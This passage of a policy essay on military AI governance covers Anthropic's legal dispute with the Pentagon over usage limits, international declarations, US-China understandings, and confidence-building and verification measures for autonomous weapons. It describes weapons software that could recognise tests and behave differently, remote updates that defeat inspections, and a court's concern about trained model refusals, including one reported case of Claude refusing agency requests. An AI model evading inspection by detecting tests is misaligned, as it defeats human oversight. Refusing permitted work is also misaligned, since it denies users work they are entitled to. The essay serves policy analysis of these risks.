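In the United States, the AI supplier Anthropic tried to add its own limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth,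 who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

Such a clause protects less than it may seem to. The Directive is only policy, so a use of AI that broke it might still be lawful, and the supplier would then have no contractual ground to object.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic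 Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government objected mainly to a company having a say at all. In February Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. By his account, the two sides disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who should set the limits.

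A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added security reasons. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had become hostile in the press, and that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If Anthropic did set that requirement, it would be unworkable in a fast-moving operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

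Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

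On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company endangers national security and the other that it is essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in early March.

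The dispute went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In California, Anthropic challenged the orders of 27 February and the designation made under the first law, a defence procurement statute. Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

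On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The defence statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. Once Claude is running on military systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

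The company lost in Washington. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and requires no bad motive, so the majority held that the two rulings could coexist. It reasoned that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts under the law as manipulating how it functions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats like sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to let the Pentagon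 treat an American company as a security threat for openly building in safety restrictions.

The majority's worry is reasonable for refusals trained into a model, since a commander can't argue with software in the middle of a battle. It is less reasonable for limits that exist only in a contract. Lin found that the military usage policy was only contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Her order describes one case in which Claude refused requests from a government agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the commercial version. Tests before deployment should reveal most refusals, but they may miss those that arise only in circumstances nobody thought to test.

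Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling stops it from enforcing the wider boycott.

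OpenAI, another supplier, states that its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This sounds close to what Anthropic wanted, but the limit's effect depends on what counts as "directing" a weapon and who decides whether a use breaks the rule.

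Limits from AI companies would do little to prevent a flash war, because a drone doesn't need a language model to return fire. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia recognised their targets with a small onboard computer. Company limits matter more for the software that plans operations and proposes targets, but the Pentagon can switch to a supplier that asks for fewer limits.

### Declarations and summits

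In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which it revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is voluntary and mostly extends American practices to other states, including legal reviews, training, and testing throughout a system's life. Under the declaration, states should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

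That last commitment would help with a drone that malfunctions. But in a flash war, every drone may do what its designers intended, so an operator watching for unintended behaviour might see none until the fleets were already fighting. The first version of the declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. Both the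 United States and China declined, so the two rivals have not endorsed the same summit document since The Hague.

### Understandings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made their clearest shared commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is one sentence long, defines no terms and provides for no inspections. It also does not cover software that detects attacks or advises leaders how to respond. If a battle at sea made leaders more likely to believe a false alarm, one of them could order a nuclear launch in response without breaking the commitment.

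After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Broadband Breakfast reports that Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official now at OpenAI, warned in November that American negotiators should know what information they can expect in return for what they share. The incident channel would help the two navies in the strait only if it reached the commanders who control the drones and both governments agreed that it covered a drone firing by mistake.

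### Measures for a crisis

Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without limiting how many weapons each side has. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and that confidence-building measures could come first. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre list many of these measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), including an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their manoeuvres.

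**Hotlines.** Suppose a drone in the strait mistakes a flare for a missile and fires, and an officer calls the other navy on a dedicated line to say it was an error. If each exchange of fire takes five seconds and the call takes three minutes to connect, 36 exchanges could happen first. The call would be too late to stop the initial battle, but it could still affect what the governments do next if the other navy believes it. Recalling the remaining drones while the other side watches would make the call more believable, because a navy planning a second attack would be less willing to give up that protection. A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

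Rivals could agree that each drone will broadcast whether it will return fire automatically or wait for a person to decide. A captain who saw that the drones ahead were in automatic mode would know to keep his distance and avoid sudden turns, which might set them off. Switching from automatic to waiting would also signal de-escalation in a form that software could recognise. But a navy can broadcast a false signal, an enemy can imitate a real one, and any broadcast helps the other side find the drone. The signals are most useful in a tense peace, when neither side wants a fight and both benefit from being understood.

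**Keep-out zones.** The navies could agree that armed drones will stay at least 30 km from the other side's ships. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would take ten minutes to cross that distance, long enough for officers to call the other side and ask about it. A missile at 700 metres per second would cross it in about 43 seconds. The zone therefore gives officers time to respond to stray drones, but very little time to respond to missiles. Many straits are also too narrow for such a zone, and a government that claims the water may refuse to keep out of it. A drone that has lost satellite navigation because of jamming may also enter by accident.

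Requiring weapons to hold fire until a person approves slows each exchange of fire to minutes and lets officers choose a weaker reply or none, but the side that waits takes losses in the meantime. If approval takes a minute and the enemy destroys a drone every five seconds, a navy that holds fire loses 12 drones before it replies. It might accept losing cheap drones, but not ships with crews.

A narrower version of the rule would let machines shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any shot at the ship or drone that launched them. Phalanx could keep working as it does now. Intercepting a missile destroys nothing the enemy would need to avenge, so it escalates a conflict much less than return fire does. This approach would fail if a navy ran out of interceptors, or if the other side's sensors mistook an interceptor for an attack.

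**Sharing information about tests.** Horowitz and Scharre also want states to be more open about how they test military AI. This wouldn't help in the first minute of a crisis, but it could affect how governments later interpret what happened. If a navy has already admitted that its drones sometimes mistake flares for missiles, its explanation for a mistaken attack will sound less like an excuse, but the navy will also have told its enemy how to provoke the drones.

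The same authors propose that nuclear powers agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms. Such an agreement would be easier to check than most promises about software, because an aircraft with a cockpit usually looks different from one without.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

An inspector can find that a drone's software waits for a person's approval before attacking, but the owner can then install an update that removes the wait without visibly changing the drone. No measurement like the neutron counts on Soviet missiles would reveal the update, and Fujimoto and Benz add that research into how neural networks reach their results has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, and private companies rather than governments lead its development.

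Remote software updates can defeat random inspections. Suppose a state secretly lets 50 of its 1,000 drones attack without approval. Inspectors who check 20 at random have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If the state gets an hour's warning and can restore the permitted software on all 50 by radio, that chance falls to almost nothing.

**Logs.** Each weapon could record what its sensors detected, what its operator ordered and when it fired. After every mission, its owner would give the other side a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered it. After an incident, investigators could open the record and check whether a person had approved the shot. Logs would be useful in the strait, because both governments would want to know who fired first. But a log can't show what a weapon will do after its next update.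 The owner could also feed false data to the recorder from the start, and many drones destroy themselves and their records when they attack. A full log would reveal what the sensors can see, so states would be reluctant to hand one over.

**Limits on visible hardware.** Satellites and inspectors can count launchers, armed vessels and large aircraft, whatever software they run. A limit of 100 armed drones in the strait would cap the size of a flash war even if both sides broke their agreements on autonomy. Small drones are much harder to count, because they fit in shipping containers, and workshops can arm civilian ones. Hardware limits also restrict remotely piloted drones as much as autonomous ones, so armed forces would have to give up a lot to accept such limits.

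An inspector could see that a drone with neither an antenna nor a cable, like those at Zaporizhzhia, has no operator after launch. But if a drone has an antenna, the inspector can't tell from the hardware whether anyone is using it.

**Inspection of testing.** A state could invite its rival to watch trials in which drones face simulated attacks and hold fire until a person responds. Observers would learn more from this than from reading millions of lines of code. But the state could show them one version and deploy another, or write software that recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test, and regulators took years to find out. Observers would also learn how to defeat the weapon. To find out how their fleets would react to each other, the two navies would have to test their software together, which rivals are very unlikely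 to do.

### How much trust is enough

Even perfect inspection would show only what a government is doing now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two difficulties. Breaking a promise may have serious consequences for a country today but few once it is much more powerful, and the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. Both difficulties apply to autonomous weapons. A future defence secretary could rewrite Directive 3000.09, and would have more reason to if the weapons had become decisive.

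A stronger kind of commitment, called a foreclosure guarantee, is an action that makes breaking the promise very hard or impossible. A navy might, for example, give its automatic guns ammunition that can destroy a missile but not a ship. Until someone changed the ammunition, the navy's restraint would not depend on software or on who was in office.

Weaker evidence may still be enough in some rivalries. In the milder version of the delegation game, state A prefers restraint if it thinks B is more likely than not to show restraint too. Suppose A puts the chance that B is restrained at 40 per cent, then inspects B's drones. A restrained B would pass the inspection 95 per cent of the time, and a cheating B would pass 40 per cent of the time. If B passes, A should raise its estimate to about 61 per cent, which is enough for A to choose restraint. An inspection that misses two cheats in five would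 be a poor basis for a nuclear treaty, but it could keep these two states from delegating.

It would not help in the harsher version, where delegating against a restrained rival is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. A would keep its promise only if it expected a penalty, such as sanctions or lost allies, worth more than the 1 it gains by breaking it. If better weapons raised the value of delegating from 4 to 10, the penalty would have to exceed 7. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary damage to a country's reputation would be enough when the gains are very large, partly because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy.
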